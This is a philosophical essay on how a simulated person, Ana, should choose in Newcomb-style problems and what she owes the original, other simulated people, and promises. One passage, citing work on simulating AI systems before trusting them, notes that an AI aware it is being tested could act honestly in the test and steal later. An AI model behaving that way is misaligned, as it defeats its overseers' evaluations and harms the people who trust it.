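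Cooper and colleagues also explore whether a player should think she might be a simulation even when nobody is literally running one. In one example, identical twins Dorothea and Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora, who reasons much like Dorothea, will make the decision twice without remembering the first time. For one pattern of similarity between them, Dorothea can reason as if Theodora runs three simulations of her for each decision. Dorothea then assigns a probability of 6/7 to being one of the six simulations, and causal reasoning allows her to follow the policy she would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

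This is an ingenious way to reconcile two approaches to making decisions, but Dorothea has little evidence that she exists in her sister's head. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that behaves exactly as she does. That is hard to accept when the thing is a simple prediction formula. If Ana can see two boxes and feel nervous, she has good reason to think she is not the formula behind a questionnaire, however well it predicts her. Cooper and colleagues also show that the method can fail when a small change in the player's policy makes the prediction jump.

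The same reasoning applies to counterfactual mugging if the predictor, Omega, may be running a simulation. In this problem, Omega flips a coin. After tails, it asks the player for $100. After heads, it rewards her if it predicts that she would have paid after tails. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* supposes that the reward is $1,000,000 and that Omega simulates the player only after heads. A player who is asked for money might then be the simulation, in which case the coin landed heads and her paying earns the original $1,000,000. If she has an even chance of being the simulation, a causal theorist should pay as long as she values a dollar for the original at more than a hundredth of a cent.

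### When she knows that she is the simulation

Suppose the predictor gives the simulated Ana convincing proof that she is simulated, so *p* is now 1. He also proves to her that he will fill the original's boxes according to her choice and then delete her, whatever she chooses.

Letting a simulated being know that it is simulated would usually defeat the purpose of the simulation. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer) discusses a woman who pays to simulate an AI system before trusting it with her savings. The paper assumes that the system either doesn't learn that it is in a simulation or can't react to knowing. Otherwise it could behave honestly in the test and steal the money later. Likewise, if the simulated Ana knows that she is simulated, her choice no longer shows what an original who doesn't know which one she is would do. But her choice can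 still benefit the original, who gets $1,001,000 if the simulated Ana takes one box and the original then takes both.

The simulated Ana has no selfish reason to prefer either option. Under the causal formula, taking one box is better if she cares about the original at all; otherwise, both options are worth 0 to her. The selfish functional theorist's formula also gives 0 for both, because she no longer has any chance of being the original.

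A selfish Ana might still have a reason to take one box. Before the scan, she would have wanted to adopt the policy "If I turn out to be the simulation, I will take one box", because it could make her rich if she turned out to be the original. An updateless agent follows this policy even after learning that she won't benefit.

Decision theorists have debated a similar question about a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Schwarz argues that it is rational to take both, since the player can see that doing so gets her $1,000 more, even though most people who take both find no million. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent, and so favour taking only the box that may hold the million. If the predictor uses simulation, a player who sees that box empty might be in a simulation meant to test how she would respond. In that case,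 the empty box doesn't show that the original player's box is empty.

Some decision theorists think that disputes like this are partly about what the player wants, rather than how she should reason. Before the scan, Ana might not mind which of the two future Anas will have a toothache. Once she knows which one she is, she would much rather the other had it. Both preferences can be reasonable, but the second conflicts with the first. Similarly, a simulated Ana who no longer cares about the original may want something different from what Ana wanted before the scan. Ana had a good reason then to commit her simulated self to one-boxing, but it is less clear that the simulated Ana has a reason to comply.

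DiGiovanni argues in *Against dynamic consistency* that Ana doesn't have to keep her commitment unless it binds her. If an earlier self can make a later self follow a beneficial plan, the earlier self should do so. Otherwise, the later self should do what is best from her own perspective, even if this leaves the two selves together worse off than they could have been. An updateless theorist can reply that someone who abandons her plans whenever they stop benefiting her will lose many opportunities. That is a good reason to become the sort of person who keeps her plans, but the simulated Ana has only a few minutes left and can't gain anything by becoming that sort of person.

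A less selfish Ana doesn't face this problem. If she went into the scanner wanting the hospital to get a new children's ward, learning that she is the simulation gives her no reason to stop wanting it, because the hospital can use the money whichever Ana she is.

### Does she owe the original anything?

The simulated Ana can give the original a million dollars without losing anything herself. Whether she is obliged to do so depends partly on how much the original needs her help. If the predictor were instead using her choice to select a treatment for the original, and a spiteful answer would leave the original paralysed, giving that answer would be like refusing to throw a life preserver to a drowning swimmer. Her obligation is less clear if the original would spend the money on a yacht. She would then be more like a driver who leaves a car park early and can give her unexpired ticket to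 someone who has just arrived. Refusing would be mean, but the other driver has no right to the ticket.

Sharing a past with the original may not give the simulated Ana a special duty to her. The original has done nothing for her since the scan, and their earlier life belongs equally to both of them. If the simulated Ana is as much the continuation of the woman who studied as the original is, she can't owe the original gratitude for her education, for example. If she is instead a new person with copied memories, she might have something to thank the original for, but she could also complain that the original let the predictor create her for a ten-minute life.

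This complaint may not justify taking both boxes. If she remembers agreeing to the scan herself, she can't easily blame the original alone. Taking both boxes would also be a strange way to punish the predictor, because he would then leave the opaque box empty and save a million dollars.

The promise to the hospital gives her a clearer reason. Ana promised only to donate her winnings, and the simulated Ana will have none. But someone who promises to donate her harvest shouldn't burn the field. If the simulated Ana made this promise before the scan, she has a duty to the hospital not to prevent the donation, at least when keeping her word requires no sacrifice. Someone who thinks the scan created a new person could say the promise was never hers, but the simulated Ana could still see how much good the money would do.

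These moral reasons are easier to act on because the simulated Ana has no selfish reason to prefer either choice. Even a weak reason can settle a choice when nothing counts against it. She might have no strict duty to enrich the original and still have more reason to take one box than two.

She may also have good reason not to take part, and being simulated does not oblige her to serve the purpose she was created for. If the predictor plans to use her answer to decide whom to swindle, for example, she should try to give an answer that makes the swindle fail, or not answer at all.

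### Living among other simulated people

Ana is alone in her simulation, but someone who suspects that her whole world is simulated has to decide how to treat everyone around her. Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, argues that this possibility should change how we live, even without specific clues. He advises us to care less about others, live more for today and be entertaining. He also advises us to keep nearby famous people happy, since our simulators may be playing them.

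One of his examples is a simulation of a party at the turn of the millennium, created so that someone from the future can attend. It lasts one night and includes only the people in the building and a few others visible from it. If the visitor leaves, the simulator may delete the guests and create people in the street instead. A guest who knew this would have a reason to discourage the visitor from leaving. She would have no reason to save for retirement, or to send money to the poor in Ethiopia, because Ethiopia would not be simulated.

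Nobody knows that they are in such a simulation, so Hanson recommends averaging over the possibilities. If a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that the distant people she wants to help don't exist, her donation does 10% less good on average. That might change a close decision, but if the donation would otherwise do a hundred times as much good as spending the money on herself, it still does ninety times as much. As Hanson says, the possibility matters more if she thinks it very likely.

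He also imagines that some of the people around us might be very simple programs, like film extras who mumble "peas and carrots" in the background. Someone who was sure her neighbour was such a program would have little reason to care about him for his own sake. But if she has talked to him for years about his divorce, she has much better evidence that he is a person than she has for a face in a distant crowd. And if she concludes that she is simulated, she has to accept that a simulated person can be conscious, since she is. She then can't conclude that her neighbour feels nothing just because he is simulated too.

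Hanson uses "should" to mean whatever satisfies the usual human preferences, such as to live long, avoid pain, have influence and see others do well. His advice is therefore mostly about prudence, and a prudent act can be wrong. He suggests, for example, that violence might help make a life dramatic enough to keep an audience interested. If a man attacked his neighbour in the hope of pleasing the simulators, the neighbour would suffer just as much as in an unsimulated world. Hanson also allows that simulators might reward praiseworthy lives, so even a selfish man can't be confident that violence would help him.

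*Simulation, self-extinction, and philosophy in the service of human civilization* (White, 2015) describes the worry that people who believed they were simulated would treat others' suffering as unimportant. White reports Bostrom's view that life should go on much as before. He also cites Jon Cogburn and Mark Silcox, who argue that bravery and honesty in a virtual world can be "just as real" as they are outside it. Their claim is plausible even if the danger is simulated. A woman who runs into a simulated fire to rescue a child believes she may burn, and if both of them are conscious, she saves someone from real pain.

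Our duties to the people around us therefore have the same basis whether or not we are simulated, though what they require may change. Suppose everyone in a simulated town learns that it will end on Friday. A man who has to repay his neighbour the following Monday no longer needs to find the money. But if he has been putting off an apology to her, he now has to make it by Thursday night, so living for today means paying her more attention.

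### When nothing depends on the choice

If duties are only about producing good results, Ana has no duty in a replay to take one box rather than two. But she can't discover that she is in a replay, because she has the same evidence and beliefs as in the first run. If she told herself that her choice was pointless because she might be in a replay, she would have told herself the same thing in the first run, when a million dollars depended on what she chose.

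The possibility of a replay doesn't change what she should do either. Suppose the predictor will replay the run 99 times, and Ana gives equal probability to being the original and to being in each of the 100 simulated runs. She then has a 1 in 101 chance of being the original, a 1 in 101 chance of being in the run that determines whether the box is filled, and a 99 in 101 chance of being in a replay. Her choice in a replay affects nothing, so the replays add 0 to each side of the causal theorist's comparison. One-boxing is still better if she values a dollar for the original at more than a tenth of a cent, as when there were only two Anas.

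If Ana takes both boxes in the replay out of greed, nobody loses anything, but she acts for the same reasons as in the first run, when the same greed cost the original Ana a million dollars. Philosophers use the term "moral luck" for cases in which people seem to deserve different amounts of blame because of something outside their control. Suppose two women each post a cruel letter, and one letter gets lost. Only one woman has an injury to make up for, but both were equally cruel. Similarly, Ana's choice in the replay reveals the same character, even though it causes no loss. Frankfurt's example supports judging her by why she acted.

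The same applies to generous choices. Suppose the Ana in the replay takes one box because she wants the hospital to have the money. Her choice doesn't help the hospital, but we can still admire her for it, as we can admire someone who jumps into a river to save a child without knowing that the child has already reached the bank.

Intentions are different when someone knows that nothing depends on what he does. If a man presses a button labelled "torture a stranger" believing it works, he is guilty of attempted cruelty even if the button isn't connected to anything. If he knows it isn't connected, he isn't attempting to hurt anyone. He might be joking or bored, or he might be enjoying the thought of someone in agony. Only the last would reflect badly on him, and a strict consequentialist could say even this isn't wrong, because it harms nobody.

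A promise is harder to assess. Suppose the last inhabitant of a sealed simulation knows he has one minute left. He promised a friend, whom the simulator has since deleted, that he would press a green button at the end instead of a red one. Neither button does anything. A consequentialist will see no reason to prefer green. Someone who thinks we can owe it to the dead to keep our promises will say he should press green, and that he has no excuse for breaking his word because he would gain nothing by pressing red.
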